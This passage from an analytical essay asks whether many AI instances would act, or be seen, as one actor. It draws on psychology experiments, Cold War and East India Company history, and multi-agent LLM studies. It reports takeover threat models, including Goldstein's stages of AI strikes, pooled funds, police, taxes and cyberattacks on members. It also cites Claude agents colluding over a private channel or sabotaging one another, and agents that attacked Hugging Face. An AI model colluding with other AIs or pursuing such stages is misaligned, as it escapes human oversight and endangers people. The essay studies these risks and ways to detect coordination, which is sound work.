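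Designers can choose all of these features without changing how the robots work. Bejarano and colleagues note that one program can control several robots while giving each a different name and voice. Viewers would then see several individuals, although a single program controlled them all. A manufacturer could also give the same name and voice to unconnected robots.

### Chatbots and the reputation of all AI

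One chatbot's bad behaviour can affect what people think of other chatbots. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally. Chatbot assistants were rated 3.93 out of 7 after the malicious version and 2.74 after the ordinary one. Human assistants were rated 3.49 and 2.67, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

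In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still made people think worse of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not make them think worse of all humans when Ezal was human. Giving the AI a name was therefore not enough to protect the reputation of other AIs. The researchers suggest that people may see AIs as more alike because AIs are outsiders. But the experiment had only about a three-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so it could have missed some damage to the reputation of humans.

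Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. In these experiments, too, people generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people.

People can think that AIs are all alike without thinking that they act together, just as someone bitten by a dog may distrust all dogs without believing that they coordinate. Observers who generalise in this way may see AI as a whole as dangerous and support restrictions on all of it, even though they do not believe that a single actor is behind it. There would then be no clear adversary for balance-of-threat theory to apply to, but people could still feel threatened.

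In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same whatever the number of agents, but people who heard them from several agents felt more social pressure and changed their opinions more. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some people in the five-agent condition moved further away from the agents' position. Participants treated the agents as a group whose agreement carried weight.

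A name and a place in a conversation can also lead people to see one AI agent as an individual. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (August 2026) describes a personalised agent called Liv in a group chat. One respondent insisted that Liv was "still a bot" but agreed that she was "one of us" and expected the group to notice if she disappeared. The paper draws on only 12 interviews, and its first author was a member of the chat. Still, someone who knows Liv in this way might not think of her as one of many instances of a model.

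People who use a chatbot under its developer's name may talk about it as one actor because they recognise its character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper, considers users who feel able to recognise Claude by its behaviour. It points out that they can do this without knowing whether they are identifying a model, a running copy or a conversation. Recognising Claude therefore does not tell them how many actors there are.

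### Applying the cues to AI instances

The cues that affect how people see human groups and robots would probably also affect how they see AI instances. The entries in the following table are inferences from those experiments, most of which involved human groups, pictures, or small numbers of robots and chatbots.

| Cue | What suggests one actor | What suggests many |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The same name and writing style everywhere | Separate brands and personas |
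| Proximity | Several instances in one conversation or data centre | Users in different countries, each with one instance |
| Common fate | An update or fault that reaches every instance at once | Customers who keep old versions, and fine-tunes that develop separately |
| Boundary | A model that only its developer can run | Published weights that anyone can alter and rename |

The same model family can look like one system to some people and like separate systems to others. A software engineer who sees every instance change overnight after an update may think of one system. A bank customer who uses a chatbot with the bank's name may not know that a hospital's chatbot runs on the same model. Several of the experiments showed participants the whole group at once, whereas most users see one instance at a time and may give little thought to the others until a fault or a news report draws attention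 to all of them.

These cues are a poor guide to what the instances are doing. A developer could license one model under ten brand names, which would make it look less unified without affecting coordination among its instances. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines a future Claude model that starts 17 instances of itself to work on a network, and considers whether they are one agent or 17. It warns that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same goal.

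Fiction may also lead people to expect an AI's instances to be more unified than they are. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) discusses the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man discovers that the AI he loves is having 8,316 other conversations at the same time. She knows about all of them, so the film presents her as one being. Instances of an ordinary chatbot do not share their conversations in this way.

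Even observers who agree that the instances form one group may not see the model itself as the actor. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people attributed less agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, to every AI in the study than to a corporation. Such observers may be more inclined to blame the company that made or runs the model. If the effect that Castano and colleagues found applies to AI, these observers' reaction would depend partly on whether they regard that company, or its home country, as an ally or an enemy.

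Results from students and online volunteers may not apply to governments. A government can employ specialists, demand records from a developer and have several departments argue over the evidence, all of which could correct a mistaken first impression. Its decisions also have consequences, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by giving the EU or a robot a high score for harmfulness. But officials use the same products and read the same news as everyone else, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments, too, tend to see other states as more united than they are.

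## Historical mistakes about whether an opponent was united

Jervis (1968) made that argument in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, which lists hypotheses about how governments misread one another. Hypothesis 9 is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". If the same is true of how people see AI systems, they are more likely to imagine unity among many instances than to overlook it.

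### Why outsiders see a plan

Jervis argues that outsiders make this mistake because they see a government's final policy but not the bargaining between departments, the misunderstandings and the ignored instructions that produced it. They then infer a rational purpose behind the policy, although they know that their own government's decisions can't be explained this way. Jervis notes the same habit in labour disputes, where each side tends to believe that a distant headquarters controls the other, and in the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tend to think the other party is more disciplined.

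The article describes two cases in which governments mistook the actions or views of some officials for a state's policy. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly concluded that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in Tokyo that favoured doing so.

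Jervis returned to the subject in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to Yuqi's wiki, a reader's notes on the book, he attributed the error to a drive to fit complex and unrelated events into one pattern, and he now called the imagined behaviour "planned" as well as centralised. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, adds that actors exaggerate their own part in other people's policies. People who make both mistakes will see several unrelated acts as one plan directed at them.

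The belief that an opponent is following a single plan is hard to correct because signs of disunity can seem to support it. If one ministry sends a friendly message and another sends a threat, an observer who assumes central control may conclude the friendly message was a trick. An observer who thinks of a company's AI instances as one agent could likewise see one instance's helpful behavior as cover for another's harmful behavior.

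Jervis supports Hypothesis 9 with examples but does not count how often governments judge an opponent's unity correctly, so how often they misjudge it is unknown. He also warns against applying psychological findings to organisations without great care. Still, the hypothesis fits a very large case, in which Western governments overestimated the unity of their main opponent for more than a decade.

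### The single Communist bloc

In the late 1940s, many American and British officials came to believe that Communists everywhere took their orders from Moscow. The historian Marc Selverstone traces this belief in *Constructing the Monolith* (2009). Four other historians discussed the book with him in *Passport* (2010), the newsletter of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations.

The image of a united Communist movement came partly from the Communists. In 1923, Grigory Zinoviev, who led the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-based organisation of the world's Communist parties, called for "a single monolithic Communist Party". The following year, the Comintern tightened its control over its members. In February 1946, Stalin gave a speech on the conflict between capitalism and socialism, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington a long telegram describing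 a worldwide movement under Moscow's direction. In 1947, the Soviet Union set up the Cominform as a successor to the Comintern.

The first major contrary evidence came in June 1948, when the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, had seemed to be one of the most orthodox Communists. Some American officials changed their minds. In a 1949 paper, Ware Adams and John Paton Davies of the State Department argued that a Communist monolith did not yet exist, and that American policy was helping Moscow create one by treating every Communist as a Soviet servant.

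Events in Asia then made the Communist powers look united. Mao Zedong's Communists took power in China in October 1949, and Mao signed an alliance with Stalin the following February. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Western governments assumed that the Kremlin had approved the invasion, and Neal Ascherson pointed out in his 2009 review of the book in the London Review of Books that they were right. China then entered the war, and Soviet pilots flew some of the aircraft on its side. Selverstone therefore replied to one of his reviewers that the belief in a monolith was incorrect but not irrational. The Communist powers did coordinate in Korea, but it was a mistake to assume that they would coordinate on everything and continue to do so indefinitely.

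Historians disagree about how sincerely officials held the belief. John Lewis Gaddis wrote that American statesmen never believed in an international Communist monolith. Ascherson finds that hard to accept after reading Selverstone, but he agrees that officials were divided throughout. Curt Cardwell, the harshest of the four SHAFR reviewers, complains that Selverstone never considers whether officials exaggerated Communist unity to win support in Congress. Some officials who privately doubted that unity kept quiet because they feared the American public's reaction. A government's public statements about an opponent's unity are therefore imperfect evidence of what its officials believe.

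The British were more inclined than the Americans to think that Mao would sooner or later reject Soviet leadership. They recognised his government and kept up relations with it even after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Britain and the United States were close allies with much the same evidence, but they drew different conclusions about how many opponents they had in Asia.

### Eleven years of estimates

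Some American intelligence analysts noticed friction between Moscow and Beijing early on. *The CIA and Double Demonology* (Ford, 1998) dates the first warnings from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to April 1952, when a study compared Soviet and Chinese propaganda and found differences over Soviet aid in Korea and China's rank in the Communist world. By November 1954, another study used the word "conflict". Most of the evidence came from public speeches and broadcasts in which each side criticised the other indirectly, for instance by attacking a third party.

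Official opinion changed more slowly. The table below gives the main conclusions, as reported by Ford, of the National Intelligence Estimates, which were the agreed judgments of all the US intelligence agencies.

| Date | Judgment on the alliance |
|---|---|
| 1952 | The Kremlin does not completely control Beijing, which has some capacity to act independently. |
| 1956 | Shared aims and Chinese dependence will prevent any significant weakening until at least 1960. |
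| 1957 | Conflicts of interest will probably arise, but neither side is at all likely to let them damage solidarity. |
| 1959 | Reconciling the two countries' interests will probably get harder, but neither has a feasible alternative to the alliance. |
| Earlier in 1960 | Discord has risen sharply and the relationship "is not a monolith", but the forces holding it together will stay stronger for five years. |
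| December 1960 | The differences are so basic that a genuine resolution is unlikely. |
| February 1962 | The chance of avoiding a definitive split this year is no better than even. |
| 1963 | The dispute rests on incompatible national and party interests. |

The change of tone in December 1960 followed much better evidence. In July, Moscow had abruptly ordered its experts in China to leave within the month. Soviet and Chinese delegates had denounced each other at international meetings, and American and allied intelligence services had obtained copies of angry letters between the two parties. The CIA staff study *The Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1961) traced the quarrel from June to November 1960 over world strategy, China's domestic and foreign policies, and relations among Communist parties.

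Many senior American officials still doubted that China and the Soviet Union were splitting. In 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might be feigning the disagreement. When the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek argued in 1960 that a split was impossible, President Dwight Eisenhower said he found nothing to disagree with. Kennan, who had earlier hoped that China would follow Tito's example, predicted in May 1962 that relations between Moscow and Beijing would ease. John McCone, by then director of the CIA, said in 1963 that he did not expect a final break. A few CIA officers, including the head of counterintelligence, James Angleton, continued to believe for years that the two governments were staging the dispute to deceive the West.

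Ford was one of the analysts who argued that the split was real, so his account of who was right and who was slow may be biased. But the estimates and minutes he quotes were written at the time, and they show a long delay. *Washington's view of the Sino-Soviet split, 1961–63* (2000) attributes Washington's reticence to divided opinion, bureaucratic caution, mental inertia and a traditional view of intelligence as purely advisory. It also finds that as officials accepted the split, they came to regard Moscow as less menacing than Beijing. Walt's theory requires this kind of comparison between threats, which officials could not have made while they saw a single bloc.

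Specialist knowledge did not always help. Ford recalls a 1960 meeting at which experts on Communist theory told analysts who expected a Sino-Soviet split that they had "19th-century minds" because they thought in terms of national interests. The theorists called the quarrel a "non-antagonistic contradiction", a Marxist term for a disagreement that need not end in conflict. In 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

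Part of the delay may have come from the evidence arriving bit by bit. Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that people find it easier to fit contrary information into an existing image when it comes this way than when it comes all at once. They can dismiss each item as minor or treat it as an exception.

Suppose an official starts out 95 per cent sure that an alliance is sound, so the odds that it is breaking are 1 to 19. Suppose each public quarrel is twice as likely if the alliance is breaking as if it is sound. One quarrel raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 per cent, and five independent quarrels raise them to 32 to 19, or 63 per cent. An official who dismisses each quarrel and returns to the original belief will still be 95 per cent sure after the fifth that the alliance is sound.

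An official who suspects that the dispute is staged learns less from each quarrel. If the two governments could easily fake a quarrel, one might be only 1.1 times as likely when the alliance is really breaking as when it is intact, and five quarrels would raise the probability of a real break from 5 to 8 per cent. Angleton's conclusion was wrong, but anyone who shared his suspicion had reason to ignore most of the public evidence.

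It is unclear how much damage the mistake did. Selverstone suggests that it harmed American policy in Vietnam, but he concedes that its influence on the practice of foreign policy is difficult to prove. Ascherson thinks that the arguments about monoliths made no difference to the outcome of the Cold War. Ford notes that in the mid-1960s many in Washington saw China and the Soviet Union as cooperating to support North Vietnam, which revived the image of a single bloc. Two rivals that help the same side in a war may still be a joint problem for its enemy, so recognising that opponents are split isn't enough to predict how far they will act together.

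### Why a demand for unity can cause a split

Walt's 1985 article gives a reason why the Communist bloc split. He distinguishes ideologies that call for obedience to one central leadership from those that leave each government to manage its own affairs. Monarchies or liberal democracies can support one another without any of them giving up authority. In a movement such as the Comintern or pan-Arabism, which sought to unite the Arab countries, every member government except the leading one is expected to give up some of its power.

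Such a movement also turns policy disputes into disputes about legitimacy. If a government justifies its rule by claiming to follow the correct doctrine, a foreign leader who interprets that doctrine differently threatens its right to rule. Stalin could not easily tolerate Tito's independence without admitting there was more than one way to be a good Communist. After Stalin's death, Mao's claim to have contributed to Marxist theory raised the same difficulty for Stalin's successors. Among the Arab states, Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 under Gamal Abdel Nasser, but Syria left in 1961. Syria and Iraq later became bitter rivals, although branches of the same pan-Arab party, the Ba'ath, ruled both.

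Ford and his colleagues favoured a different explanation from Walt's. They traced the Sino-Soviet split mainly to national interests, including China's wish for nuclear weapons and its resentment over territory that Russia had taken. The two explanations are compatible, since a government with interests of its own has more reason to resent a foreign authority. But they could lead to different predictions about a movement whose members want the same things. If those members all claimed the right to lead, Walt's explanation would still predict conflict, whereas one based on interests would predict little. Walt also does not treat ideology as the main force in alliances, and Wikisum's *Walt* reports his view that it has far less influence than people tend to think.

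The argument suggests that cooperation among AI systems under one central system would be fragile if each had its own position to protect. Fine-tuned models controlled by competing companies might resemble Communist governments in this respect, because each company would lose control if its model began taking orders from another company's. Unmodified copies of one model may have no such positions. A copy has no population to govern and no claim to rule that it would weaken by following another copy, so the history of the Comintern is weak evidence that copies would come into conflict.

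### A trading company among Indian states

It is harder to find cases of the opposite mistake, in which observers fail to see that scattered activities belong to one rising power. The East India Company, a London trading corporation given a royal charter in 1600, is a plausible example. In the eighteenth century, it acquired an army and a large part of India, and by 1818 no Indian power could match it.

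For a long time, Indian rulers had good reasons to treat the Company as one more local participant. It ran separate establishments, called presidencies, in Bombay, Madras and Calcutta, each with its own troops and local alliances. It also took up roles that already existed in Indian politics. At Plassey in 1757, it defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of his own commander, Mir Jafar, and of local bankers, who expected a more agreeable ruler. In 1765, the Mughal emperor appointed it to collect the revenues of Bengal, which on paper made the Company one of his officials.

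Even the East India Company was not fully united. In 1775, its Bombay presidency signed a treaty with one claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated much of central and western India. The Company's authorities in Calcutta rejected the treaty and in 1776 made a different one with his opponents. A Maratha minister who concluded that he was dealing with several English powers would have been partly right.

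Yet the rulers recognised the danger well before they lost. In 1764, the deposed ruler of Bengal, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor fought the Company together at Buxar and were beaten. In 1780, Mysore, the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad formed another coalition. William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019) describes how the Maratha minister Nana Phadnavis warned that the English meant to subdue the Indian states one at a time by enlisting some against the others.

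The coalition failed because its members had other enemies and could make separate deals. The Company's governor-general, Warren Hastings, drew the Nizam out of the coalition, and the Marathas made peace in 1782 while Mysore was still fighting. From 1790 to 1792, the Marathas and the Nizam fought alongside the Company against Mysore and shared in the territory Mysore lost. When the Company fought two Maratha leaders in 1803, a third, Holkar, stayed out. He went to war only the following year, after the other two had made peace.

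Historians give different weight to the Company's own strength. Philip Stern, in *The Company-State* (2011), argues that it had been a kind of government since the seventeenth century, so anyone who saw it only as a group of merchants had misunderstood it long before Plassey. C. A. Bayly emphasised how much its expansion depended on Indian merchants, bankers and soldiers, many of whom gained by working with it. On either account, failure to recognise the Company as a political power best explains the years before the 1760s. After that, rivalry among the rulers and the Company's money and troops explain more. The later wars are evidence that states can identify an opponent correctly and still fail to combine against it.

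The Company also sold protection through subsidiary alliances, under which a ruler paid for Company troops on his territory and largely gave up an independent foreign policy. Such a ruler might understand that the Company was dangerous, but by then its soldiers were part of his own defences.

### From states and movements to AI instances

In all of Jervis's examples, the observer had already identified an opponent. American officials overestimated how tightly Moscow held the Communist parties together, but they already saw international Communism as a party to the conflict. Hypothesis 9 describes what people do after they have identified an opponent, and they may not identify a group of AI instances as one. If a hospital's scheduling agent and a bank's chatbot came from different suppliers, officials might never ask whether the two were coordinating, and so would not overestimate how closely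 they were.

Hypothesis 4 is more useful for this earlier stage. Jervis distinguishes three ways an observer can fail to recognise something. The observer may have no concept of it, may have the concept but think nothing real fits it, or may accept that such things exist but not that one is present. He suggests that Chinese officials in the mid-nineteenth century had no adequate concept of the Western powers. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew that a state could have unlimited ambitions but did not think that Germany under Hitler was such a state.

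Jervis expects mistakes to be hardest to correct when people lack the relevant concept, and easiest when they know the concept but fail to apply it. Many officials today would probably make the second kind of mistake about AI. They know from films what it would mean for many machines to act as one, and may regard the idea as fiction for that reason.

If officials start out believing that the instances are separate, the same bit-by-bit process that prolonged the belief in a Communist monolith would make them slow to see a connection. An official who is 95 per cent sure that two systems are unconnected could dismiss one suspicious coincidence after another, just as Eisenhower's officials dismissed one quarrel after another. The Communist case therefore suggests that governments are slow to change their minds about how many opponents they face, as well as that they tend to count too few. Whether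 they count too few or too many with AI may depend mostly on what they believe at the start.

Moscow and Beijing also published their arguments, so any analyst of the Sino-Soviet dispute who knew the languages could compare them. Outsiders studying AI may not be able to do the same, because messages between AI instances are usually in the private records of whoever runs them. If the instances belong to several companies, perhaps no single analyst has both sides of a conversation.

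A clear first case could quickly change how observers interpret later evidence. Jervis cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people needed a long look to identify playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red spade. After correctly identifying one, they recognised others much faster. He also argues that a painful experience makes governments more likely to see the same danger in ambiguous evidence, as memories of Hitler did after 1945. Governments that had missed one group of cooperating AI systems might then suspect coordination in every cluster of similar failures, including those caused only by a faulty update.

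## The dispute over whether AI instances would form one side

Such a suspicion would be justified only where AI systems act together, and writers on advanced AI disagree about how far they would. Some describe a large population of instances as if it were one power. Others expect the instances to have different owners and aims, and to cooperate imperfectly, as people do. The argument is mostly about systems far more capable than today's, so experiments on current models can inform but not settle it.

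### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state, who must assess and respond to the country. In a Fortune article on the essay, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that powerful AI may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

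Picturing AI as a country makes the adviser's task familiar, since she can estimate its strength and intentions much as Walt would. But Amodei has already grouped the instances for her by having the country appear in one place at one time. A real adviser would first have to notice that 50 million instances, working for thousands of different employers, belonged together.

Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses could have "an extremely wide range of motivations and behavior", from complete obedience to aims that people would find alien. He might mean that nobody knows what the geniuses will want as a group, in which case they would still form a country, though a less predictable one. If he means that they will differ from one another, the 50 million may no more form a country than the world's 50 million best chess players do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduces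 the passage with the words "AI with nation-state power" and quotes the 50 million geniuses, but replaces the caveat with an ellipsis.

### How well copies would coordinate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that his argument depends on coordination. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, considers whether AI systems would win if they attacked people, leaving aside why they might attack. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ basic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second, so the same computers could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for computers to run more copies.

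These numbers do not show that the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that people build AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He suggests in a footnote that the systems could coordinate by opening email accounts, which explains how they might communicate but not why they would agree. If his estimates are roughly right, he has shown that unity among AI systems would be extremely dangerous, but not how likely it is.

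People who expect copies to be united usually point to how easily developers can copy and change them. A developer can make a million copies of a model and send the same fine-tune to all of them, whereas a nation cannot copy a loyal citizen. Merging two AI systems may also be much easier than joining two human brains. On this view, the unitary-actor assumption would be safer for millions of instances of one model family than for the states to which realists have always applied it.

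Identical values would not necessarily put AI instances on one side. If 1,000 copies each want their own task finished first, and there are too few chips for all of them, their shared preference puts them in conflict. They would not compete in this way if they all wanted the same outcome and didn't care which copy brought it about. Copies that share weights could be in either position, depending on what their training and instructions have led them to want.

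Someone also has to send mass updates. As long as the developer sends them, they give it control over the copies, and it can use the next update to remove a dangerous tendency. Updates would unite the copies against people only if the copies, or someone who wanted them to attack, controlled the servers.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he disagrees about when this will matter. He thinks this ability is a matter of degree, and that it will grow in small steps, vary from one AI to another, and not come automatically with greater intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world while AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans, so people would never have to face a flawlessly united AI coalition while they were still in charge.

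Barnett also expects AI systems with different values to rely on law, trade and compromise, because even the strong usually lose more by fighting. A group that cooperates unusually well would not necessarily overthrow the legal system around it. His critics doubt that this arrangement would last once human labour had lost most of its value, since AI systems might then gain more by taking people's land and capital than by trading with them.

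The critics also reply that gradual growth could still end with AI systems acting as a single agent. Barnett answers that people would see power concentrating step by step, notice the harm before it became extreme, and have time to pull back.

That answer depends on observers recognising the change, and they might not. If coordination improved a little each year, the evidence would be piecemeal, like the evidence of the Sino-Soviet split that American officials dismissed for so long. A group can also be dangerous without perfect unity. The East India Company's presidencies signed contradictory treaties, but the Company still defeated the Indian states one after another. Barnett's argument is more persuasive against a sudden, perfectly united attack than against a slow one by systems that cooperate fairly well.

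### AI systems on both sides

AI systems with different owners and goals might also help people resist a takeover. A system with its own goals could lose as much as people would if another system came to dominate. Walt's reasons for balancing would then apply to it as well as to states.

Cold Takes considers the related objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together. "What matters", he writes, "is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He therefore counts all AIs as one side, which is the point his opponents dispute.

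A minority of dissenting AI systems could make a large difference to a takeover attempt. Suppose that people have 100 units of power without AI and that all AI systems together have 400. If no system helps people, a takeover needs just over 25 per cent of the systems to have the larger force. If 20 per cent help people, it needs more than 45 per cent. If 37.5 per cent or more help people, the takeover cannot have the larger force even if every other system joins it. These figures are invented, and force alone does not decide conflicts.

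People could not count on those systems to stay loyal, since they might join a takeover that seemed to be succeeding. There is also a little evidence that models favour other AIs, though it concerns agreeing with answers, which is very different from joining a revolt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of when models conform to a majority, found the strongest in-group favouritism when the majority was made up of other AIs, although the models did not discount a human majority.

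### War without an AI government

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, addresses the objection that AI systems could not threaten states without a government of their own. Goldstein replies that AI systems might form a government, and that they could fight a war without one.

Goldstein describes how collective action could grow in stages. AI workers might begin with strikes against the companies that use them. They could then pool money for things that benefit AI systems generally, such as research into making them more capable, and later adopt voting rules to settle what the group wants. After that, they might pay for police forces to protect AI systems from hostile humans and other AIs, and eventually impose taxes backed by force. They could use online polls to collect preferences, cryptocurrency to hold funds, and cyberattacks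 to punish members that refused to comply. Goldstein also suggests that very large AI corporations could protect the interests of AI systems and become powerful enough to rival states.

If AI systems had no government of their own, a war between them and humans would look more like a civil war. Goldstein imagines AI systems and humans as two ethnic groups with unequal rights in one country. Even poorly coordinated systems might wage a guerrilla campaign that disrupted a human government, especially in a state with weak institutions. If they won, they might found an AI state, which could then go to war with other states.

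Goldstein claims that his analysis covers one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies, and a union or corporation of different AIs. He argues that their structure will "matter less than the structures of the game they are playing". He analyses that game with the bargaining model of war, in which two parties, A and B, divide a pot of resources. If they fight, A wins the whole pot with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of it. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With *p* at 50 per cent and *d* at 20 per cent, war is worth 0.4 of the pot to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each at least 0.4.

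The model starts with A and B already identified, so it does not help identify them. This affects its results, because *p* depends on who belongs to B. Suppose that a government believes it faces a single deployment and puts its own chance of winning at 90 per cent. War seems worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the government. If the deployment actually belongs to a union of many deployments, which correctly puts its own chance at 50 per cent, war is worth 0.4 to the union. Together they would demand 1.12 from a pot worth 1, so no peaceful split could satisfy both. Goldstein gives many reasons why people and AI systems might disagree about who would win, including unreliable tests and unfamiliar weapons, but he does not include a mistake about how many systems are on the other side.

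The adversary's structure also affects whether it can keep a promise, and Goldstein treats the inability to do so as a main cause of war. If a union of 20 independent AI groups signs a peace agreement and each group has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For a swarm that decides as one, the chance would be 95 per cent. A government should therefore be more willing to make a deal with the swarm than with the union, even if the two are equally strong.

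Goldstein's claim is more convincing for what he calls power shifts. If AI systems grow stronger every year, a government may be tempted to fight before they overtake it, and this temptation depends mostly on their combined strength. But the government must first believe the systems will fight together. Goldstein comes closest to addressing this problem of recognition when he notes that many people may assume AIs will always be docile. Officials who believed this would expect certain victory and might never consider a bargain.

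### Whether copies favour one another

Laboratory tests can show whether shared weights make current instances cooperate, though the stakes are low and the groups small. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, examined how five models treated other AI agents in seven work settings. In one, the model had to share a queue for computing time. In another, it managed a subagent whose work attracted hostile comments. The study measured how often the model helped, comforted or protected the other agent.

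Averaged across the settings, a model's rate of doing so differed by up to 13 percentage points depending on whether the other agent was from its own family. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own families better, but Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse. The researchers then changed the names that Claude saw in a setting where it could give resources to a fellow agent. Claude gave them 51 per cent of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a statistically significant effect and the underlying model did not.

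In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in larger groups. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five model families into two games. In one, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75 per cent of the votes. In the other, it had to vote members out until only a few remained. All the agents won or lost together, so no agent could gain by favouring its own family. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

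The researchers identified clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how closely the clusters matched the model families. A score near 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match. When agents saw labels, the researchers scored the clusters against those labels, even when the labels were false.

| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
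| No family labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled, false labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Instances of the same model showed almost no tendency to form a bloc until they were given labels. They then split along whatever names they saw, and colours used in place of family names had a similar effect. The split also lowered the groups' success rate at their task from 96 to 81 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that shared weights are enough to unite instances, at least among these fairly small models. It also suggests that unrelated models might start to favour one another if they were given a common name.

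In a different experiment, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, each model saw a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar it was to the other player. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, with most of the shift to cooperation happening by 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100.

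The six models that changed could have done so without caring about the other player. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. At a similarity of 90 per cent, cooperating yields 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. At 50 per cent, cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting yields 3. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. But it gives copies a reason to cooperate even if each cares only about its own task.

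Cooperation became much harder in a game with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues also derived a limit on what similarity can guarantee when *n* players reason in this way. If every pair has a similarity of *b*, a player's payoff can fall short of its payoff under the best shared strategy by as much as *R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)), where *R* is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *b* at 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 1 per cent of *R* for two players, but about 63 per cent for 100. Real groups may do much better than this worst case. For exact copies, *b* is 1 and the shortfall is zero however many there are. But exact copies would need the same instructions as well as the same weights, so two customers' instances of one model would rarely qualify.

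Telling AI models that the other players are copies of themselves does not always make them cooperate more. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four copies of one model played a game in which each could put up to 10 points a round into a common pot. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to put the common good first contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when they were also told they were playing against themselves. Copies of GPT-4o showed no significant change, and copies of Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less.

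Instructions also affect what larger groups do. Cassel and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from August 2026 in which groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when they had conflicting objectives. Barnett could cite this as evidence that agents with the same weights do not automatically form one side, while his critics could answer that the agents needed very little encouragement to collude.

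### What an outside observer could detect

The most obvious sign of coordination is communication. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, organised themselves on a shared message board. An outsider might also find payments between systems, or see several systems change plans soon after one does. With records of who messaged whom and how each agent then voted, an investigator could use Del Giudice and colleagues' method to look for blocs.

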